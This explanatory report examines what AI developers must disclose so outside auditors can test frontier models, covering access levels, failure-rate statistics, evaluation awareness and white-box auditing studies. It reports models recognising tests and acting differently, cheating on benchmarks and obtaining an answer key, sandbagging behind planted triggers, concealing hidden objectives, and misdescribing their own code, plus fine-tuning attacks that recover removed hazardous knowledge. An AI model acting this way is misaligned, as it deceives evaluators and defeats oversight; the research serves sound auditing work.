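# What AI developers must disclose so that outsiders can test and monitor their systems against safety standards

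## Standards, testers and the information between them

In third-party AI assessment, outsiders examine an AI system or the company that built it. They look for dangerous abilities in new models, try to break the models' safeguards, and check whether developers keep their published safety promises. What they can conclude depends on the information they have, and developers hold most of it. Anyone writing a law, standard or contract on AI safety therefore has to decide which internal facts a developer must disclose, and to whom.

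In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by early December six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have.

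### Models and the standards they must meet

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text by computing a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking among the likely ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training. During training, software runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the words that follow. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the answers and actions they want, until it follows instructions, writes software and refuses some requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. A programmer can tell what an accounting program will do by reading its source code, but can't read a model's behaviour from its weights in the same way, so both developers and outsiders have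 to discover much of it by experiment.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can lose that status as better ones are released. The paper uses capability rather than training cost as the criterion because capability bears more directly on risk. Including systems in the definition matters because customers use a model together with filters, tools and other software. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can send requests but cannot copy the model. Some developers publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

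A safety standard is a stated condition that a system or company must meet. A legislature, a standards body or the developer itself may set it. Developers can set standards in a frontier AI framework, which contains their written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Some conditions concern what a model can do, such as whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Others concern how the model tends to behave, since a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. Conditions may also cover how well the safeguards withstand attacks, or what the company does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, who can stop a release and how it protects the weights from theft.

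In practice, an outsider may need several kinds of evidence to check a single safety argument. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic relied on limits to the model's ability to hide its reasoning and carry out complex plans, on an assessment that had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and on monitoring and security measures that would make ambitious harm difficult. A draft also relied on Anthropic's expectation that, without further safeguards, it would not give the model wider security permissions than a single employee has.

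### Testing, monitoring and audit

Testing means examining a system at a given time under conditions the tester chooses. In August 2026, for example, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab.

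Monitoring is ongoing observation of a system in use, or of a company's conduct. Anthropic monitors part of the activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, for signs of misbehaviour by the model. METR recommended raising the monitored share from 10% to nearly all activity.

An audit is a structured check of whether stated requirements are met, and it ends in a signed report. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of every new model's hacking ability before release. An auditor would compare release dates with the test records, interview the staff who ran the tests, and sign a report on whether the developer had met this requirement. Such work combines what Brundage and colleagues call verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or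 organisation. Brundage and colleagues add that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of an audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore propose combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring.

### Kinds of access

The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

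- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing of the model's internals.
- Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box access lets a tester work with the weights, the model's internal activity and its gradients (measures of how small changes in the input or the weights would alter the result), and retrain the model.
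- Outside-the-box information consists of facts about a system that are not in the model itself: training data, methods, internal test results, safeguards and company records.

The first three form a scale. Outside-the-box information does not belong on it, because a tester may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or may read the company's files without ever running the model. Not all of this information is written down. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it obtained non-public evidence both in writing and verbally (METR, 2025). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents may be no more useful to them than none.

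AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) calls for evaluators to examine companies' training, deployment, oversight, operational and safeguard practices as well as the systems themselves. Much of what they would examine is outside-the-box information.

### The public, the regulator and the confidential tester

Public disclosure lets anyone check the reasoning that rests on the disclosed facts, but it also gives those facts to competitors and attackers. A regulator is a public authority that can demand information and act on it where the law allows, and lawmakers in Europe and some American states have begun to write such powers into law. A confidential tester agrees not to pass on the information it receives, and publishes its conclusions. Testers have mostly depended on developers' consent. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI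 models, describes the access that several companies have given before release as voluntary.

Developers have reasons to prefer sharing information confidentially. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report evidence and conclusions.

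METR's review of the sabotage report is a good example of how this can work. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities that dangerous goals were very unlikely. Judging that argument requires knowing how much the scale and training changed between the two models, which Anthropic did not publish but described to METR in private. From that information and its own measurements, METR concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour could not give strong assurance about the newer one. METR reworded this passage during Anthropic's review of the text to reveal less. Readers learned that the inference was weaker than Anthropic had suggested, but not what had changed between the models.

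METR could check whether the fact supported the claim, but it relied on Anthropic for the fact itself. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. Private evidence can help a developer, too. METR had objected that there was limited evidence on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded power-seeking, and it reduced the objection from significant to minor after Anthropic supplied more results from its scans of those tasks. The scans had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

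How much the public loses depends on what stays private. Five passages were missing from the public version of the sabotage report, and METR, which had read them, judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk. Later in the year, the gap between what Anthropic said publicly and privately was wider. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the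 July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers must take them largely on trust.

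A regulator can narrow that gap even if full audit reports aren't published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version.

### The argument for privileged access

The case for requiring developers to open their systems and files to outsiders has a simple form.

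1. To say that a system or company meets a safety standard is to make a claim, which may be true or false.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence that bears on the claim, and gains from a favourable verdict.
3. Public evidence cannot settle some of these claims.
4. Therefore an outsider who is to check those claims needs privileged access, meaning access to a system or to information that the public does not have.

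Many safety claims are too vague to be plainly true or false. METR complained that Anthropic never specified, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that assessors find it notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what they intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Where a standard lacks a clear test, more access may only give the parties more to disagree about.

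Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the same company that competes on capability and speed must decide when its product is too risky to release, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early. An episode from the sabotage report partly supports this. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed believed improved tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much without details of the process. It learned of the original answers from a document Anthropic had published.

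Developers also benefit when an audit finds faults early. Brundage and colleagues list this among the benefits of an audit, along with the trust of business customers, so scrutiny is not always against a company's interest. Developers usually control the evidence that testers need. With open-weight models, outsiders already have the weights, though they may still know little about the training data or the company's decisions.

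The sharpest disagreement is over what public evidence can settle. Brundage and colleagues value tests that need no special access, but they expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may use some dangerous systems only internally or offer them only to selected customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, likewise expect companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Developers may also publish less to avoid helping people defeat their safeguards. As systems grow more complex, a final answer reveals less about how the system produced it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately perform below their ability. These are forecasts, and they apply to some claims far more than to others.

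Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also addresses only source code, which is just one of the things an auditor might ask for. Querying alone also has statistical limits.

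METR's reviews support both sides. In March it reported that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and that it would have been less confident had Opus 4.6 not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Two months later METR (2026) accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions, that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR relied partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The November assessment of research speed supports the other side, because the public could not see most of its most informative evidence.

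Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows only that checking certain claims requires access, not that access is enough. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes that objection in its title. The argument also leaves open how much access a tester needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that external evaluators often work with limited access to the model, limited information and little time. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

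## What a model's outputs can and cannot show

Black-box testing needs little from a developer beyond access to an API, the interface that customers' programs use. It is inexpensive, and few secrets can leak because the developer hands over no weights or internal documents. The tester also examines the product that people use, with its filters and standing instructions in place. A single confirmed failure can disprove a safety claim, such as that a model never helps with a certain kind of attack, even if nobody knows what caused the failure.

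Queries can also uncover behaviour that no developer has announced. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, compared 24 models from six families using only their outputs. When the user appeared to be a well-known Anthropic researcher, 22 models stated less confidence that they would act as they had just said they would. The drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

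When a tester looks for a dangerous ability, a success proves that the model has it, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly or set the wrong task. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. The tasks did not give the quick upper bound on the model's abilities that METR had hoped for, and METR would have had to build harder ones to find it. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 in the autumn, it again supplemented its own tests, this time with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

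### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all uses, and a tester checks N uses picked independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

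After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. This means only that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but at 0.1% a service with 10 million uses a day would fail 10,000 times a day. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests with no failures.

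Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the failure. It might be acceptable for rude answers but not for usable instructions for making a pathogen.

The calculation holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and even small differences can change the results substantially. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked 17 text models and 6 speech models whether they were human. The text models disclosed that they were AIs in response to between 8% and 92% of direct questions, depending on the model. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A tester who words every question in the same style therefore measures the failure rate only for that style.

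The tests must also be independent of one another. In 2025 Anthropic had a set of scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by Willison (2025). A thousand runs without misbehavior on such a set would be much weaker evidence than a thousand such runs in separate situations, because a model that behaves well in one variant will probably behave well in the next.

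Developers' own tests often don't aim to sample ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes about 4,100 sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5.1 using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic chose situations it thought would be revealing or dangerous. It warns that some of the scores are hard to interpret as absolute rates and are useful mainly for comparing models. Most sessions were in English, and few covered very long tasks. So nobody can get a failure rate for public use by putting the number of clean sessions into the formula.

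Graders also make mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 6/N. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and concluding from the model's account of its work that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model's account did not match its code.

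The formula does not help against someone who searches for failures on purpose, because an attacker does not pick requests at random from ordinary traffic. A prompt that defeats the safeguards may be so odd that no ordinary user would type it, in which case random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once an attacker has found it, they can reuse it and share it. Even an attacker with no strategy can succeed by trying many times. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers who want to know how well a system resists attack therefore have to attack it, and a clean result means that those testers found no failures with the tools and time they had.

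### The case against relying on black-box access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on queries, which were then the main method in the outside audits that developers had volunteered for. Their argument has five premises.

1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).
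2. Queries reach the whole system at once. The tester cannot study the model apart from the filters around it, or check whether the test questions were in the training data.
3. Results depend on the tester's choice of inputs and can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's behaviour on it and leave the flaw in place.
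4. Queries give unreliable explanations. Methods that vary the input often misidentify the cause of a decision, and a model's own account of its reasons tends not to match how it reached the answer.
5. Queries offer little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may not remove the underlying problem.

They conclude that white-box access and outside-the-box information allow substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had.

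Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of queries cannot give a guarantee without additional assumptions. One such assumption is that the queries are randomly sampled from real use. This sampling gives a bound on how often a system fails, which is enough for some standards, but it can never show that no failure exists.

Claude Fable 5 illustrates the second premise. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of its tasks and included the older model's answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither company's scores show what Fable 5 would have answered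 without the safeguards, which a tester of dangerous abilities needs to know, though they are reasonable ways to score the product.

The last two premises matter less for a tester who only has to decide whether a system meets a standard, because that tester can report a failure without explaining or fixing it. The tester does need explanations if the standard requires them, as some European rules on automated decisions may.

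Casper and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of attack methods that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective ones. This is a good objection to their case for internal access. They answer that methods with such access find different failures, such as strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. But researchers built several successful attacks of this type on openly available models and then used them against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they did not have. A tester limited to queries can do the same if some open model is similar enough for the attack to carry over.

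Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge, so even an auditor with the weights has to work with incomplete evidence. Their argument shows that querying a model leaves some questions unanswered, and how much this matters depends on the claim being tested. The third premise, that results can mislead, has strengthened the most since 2024 because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

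### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It undermines a test only if the model behaves differently when it detects one, because users may then see behaviour that the test did not show.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.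 Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 where the model was acting as an agent (carrying out a task with tools). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in that earlier study did worse than a simple human baseline.

These scores have some weaknesses. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they measured what a model can work out when prompted. A model may not consider the question unprompted, and it may not answer honestly.

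Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they think they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" during a test of political flattery that they themselves called somewhat clumsy. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which the model voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic then withheld the full results of its blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them as tests and the company did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw its highest rates of test awareness yet in Meta's Muse Spark. Removing test-aware examples from training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Eval Awareness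 is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers had filtered out such examples at an early stage.

It is unclear whether stated suspicions of being tested are becoming more or less common in models' outputs. Zhong and colleagues found mentions of being in a test in 31% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an earlier model, but in under 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models. Yet Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. These results may conflict because the tests differ. Zhong and colleagues mostly used short questions and grading tasks, whereas Anthropic's audits place the model in elaborate invented situations.

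A low rate of stated awareness would not settle whether a model recognizes tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). A simple measurement of each model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. But for every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did.

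Anthropic has published internal measurements of its models' awareness of being tested. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the company's April findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic counted transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the April one, which counts something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 compared several ways of measuring awareness in one model and found that they agreed only weakly.

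cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. There is some evidence on other models. When Anthropic damped internal signals related to test awareness in Mythos 5, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Only one of the three signals it tried had a clear effect, and Anthropic had deliberately picked scenarios in which the model often voiced suspicion. peralice told models outright that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative.

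A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it has concluded that nothing it does in the test has real consequences. On a test of ability, it may score higher than its ability warrants. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answer key.

Recognising tests can greatly weaken the earlier bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, always behaves well when it does, and rarely mistakes ordinary requests for tests. Only 300 of the clean results are then evidence about ordinary use. The bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 possible failures a day at 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound for ordinary use. The 300 may also be the least informative tests, since Anthropic found that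 awareness of being tested was higher in more suspicious scenarios, which tend to have the most at stake.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test. The decision was defensible, but test awareness does not make every result worthless. Some situations would look suspicious even if they were real, and Anthropic points out that if a model behaves just as cautiously in real high-stakes work, its behaviour in the test still reflects its behaviour in use. The company could not tell whether this was the case because it had no reliable source of comparable real transcripts.

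Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. In Anthropic's measurements, models' awareness of being tested was lowest in scenarios built from real programming sessions. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, went further, telling Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, and an auditor would want invented scenarios for dangers that have not yet appeared and real records to check those scenarios against. But auditors cannot get real records just by querying a model. Li and colleagues had to assemble theirs from public collections, which they say are unlikely to match any provider's actual traffic.

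## What access to the inside of a model adds

Access to the model itself can give outsiders some of the information that queries don't. A developer can grant different levels of access, from the probabilities behind a single answer to a full copy of the weights. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described outsiders' access to model internals as highly limited.

### Next-word probabilities

An ordinary chat shows the words that a model picked but not their probabilities. A tester who can see the probabilities can work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a harmful answer has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, each calculated from the words before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

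0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

A tester who only sampled answers would need about 10,000 queries on average to see this answer once. But that figure is for one exact wording, and a model can usually give the same harmful advice in many ways. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can also use probabilities to estimate performance on ordinary tests directly, which makes the scores more precise by reducing random variation from sampling.

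Sharing the probabilities poses a modest risk to the developer, because outsiders can use them to infer facts about the model's size and architecture, which companies treat as trade secrets.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is a version without trained refusals. Charnock and colleagues class access to it as black-box because testers query it like any other model, although the public never uses this version. It helps testers tell whether a model cannot do a dangerous task or just refuses to. If the helpful-only version succeeds where the public version refuses, the product's safety depends on its refusals and filters, and testers know to concentrate on those.

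Some developers already provide this access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 access to a version without filters or training to avoid harm. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks.

A helpful-only model may still perform below its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that if a developer trains away only the explicit refusals, the model may quietly underperform instead. The main danger in sharing a helpful-only model is misuse, since a malicious tester could ask it for help with a cyberattack. But the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access at any time.

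### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Testers use it to find abilities that a model does not show when asked. The developer may have suppressed these abilities, or the model may be sandbagging, or concealing what it can do.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested sandbagging detection in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by underperforming on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other team, of three or four people, had to identify them. In the first phase, this team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. After 160 hours of work, it had classified one model correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and named one of the sandbagging models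 as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and after 80 more hours it had classified two of the five correctly.

The team had run out of time to train every model on every test. The researchers later found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better at measuring capability than at detecting sandbagging. A model that starts sandbagging on its own may also be harder to bring to full performance than one with a planted trigger.

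In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether modifying a model gives a better estimate of its worst behaviour than searching for bad inputs. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They took versions from several stages of training for each method and added one publicly available model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, of which five changed only the input and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. They measured success by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

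The original model scored 70%. The most successful method for removing the knowledge cut this to 26% and left the model's other abilities largely intact. The best input attack then raised the score only to 28%, but the best modification to the model raised it to 66%. A tester limited to inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well for 60 of the 65 when compared with a private input attack that the UK AI Security Institute contributed and most of the researchers had not seen. In a smaller experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks.

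How well these numbers measure risk depends on what an attacker can do. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so for such a model 66% directly measures the danger. Users of a closed model can often send only text and may never recover what fine-tuning recovers, so fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate that allows for input attacks nobody has yet discovered. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for loads well above those expected in use. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack did better than fine-tuning on five models. All the models came from one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems.

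Fine-tuning access creates more security risk than query access because a successful test produces a model with weaker safeguards, along with the examples that weakened them. Both could help an attacker if they leaked.

### Internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A tester can train a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to detect properties such as whether the model is lying. A tester can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its activations, then observe how its behaviour changes.

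Both techniques can help with models that recognise tests without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an Anthropic measurement in which Claude Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested without saying so in 6.5% of cases, and said so in 0.8%. The 29% reported earlier for the same model came from a different count. Steering can then show how the model behaves when its internal signs of suspicion are weaker. Apollo argues that if a company steers its models for its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because outsiders can't otherwise check results that rest on steering.

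In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help in detecting lies. They trained probes on conversations with four open-weight models, some of which had instructions to deceive. They again used AUROC, this time to score how well the probes told lies from honest replies. Without activations, probes trained on 3,000 conversations averaged 0.90. With activations from a single layer, probes reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so a developer might be able to provide most of the benefit while exposing little of the model.

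The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. With full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models under pressure chose an answer they would not normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. Poor performance on new kinds of lies is a serious weakness in an audit, because an auditor does not know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

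Activations also reveal more about a model's design than probabilities do. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone with enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Running the tester's tools on the developer's own servers reduces this risk.

### Full weights

A tester with a copy of the weights can use all these techniques without asking the developer to run anything, so the developer cannot see which tests the tester chooses, limit their number or quietly substitute another model. The tester can also compare two models in detail. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods based on prompts. A similar comparison might help check a claim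 like Anthropic's that Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, though it would probably be harder for two models that differ in many ways.

A leaked copy of the model's weights is the worst outcome for the developer, because the developer cannot take it back and whoever holds it can run the model and train away its safeguards. Testers can get most of the technical benefits without a copy, by working with activations, gradients and fine-tuning through an interface or on the developer's premises. Giving them the weights mainly makes them more independent.

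### Searching for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

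Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The team that failed had only API access, and Goyal and colleagues attribute the other teams' success to having the weights and the training data. This suggests that access mattered, but only one team was limited to the API, so differences in skill or luck might also explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each contributed.

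Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that two kinds of tools were key to winning: interpretability tools, which help people make sense of a model's internal activity, and a tool for searching the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel with the same tools and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These results may be better than they would be on a new model, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents.

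*AuditBench* is a much larger successor involving some of the same researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then gave each version either weaker or stronger training against confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make 10 guesses per attempt.

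With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective tool had a second AI write many fragments of plain text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. This raised the rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. The next best tools were one that made the model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) and one that made it begin its answer with chosen words (51.6%).

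Tools that used internal activity did worse. On the versions easiest to audit, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. A steering tool meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3% overall, because models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

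The auditing agent did not always make good use of useful evidence. One hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An interpretability tool pointed to activity related to competitive programming, but the agent did not connect this to the behaviour and asked generic questions about puzzles and code. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a later study of planted biases in clinical models, therefore measures how informative a tool's output is separately from how well the auditing agent uses it.

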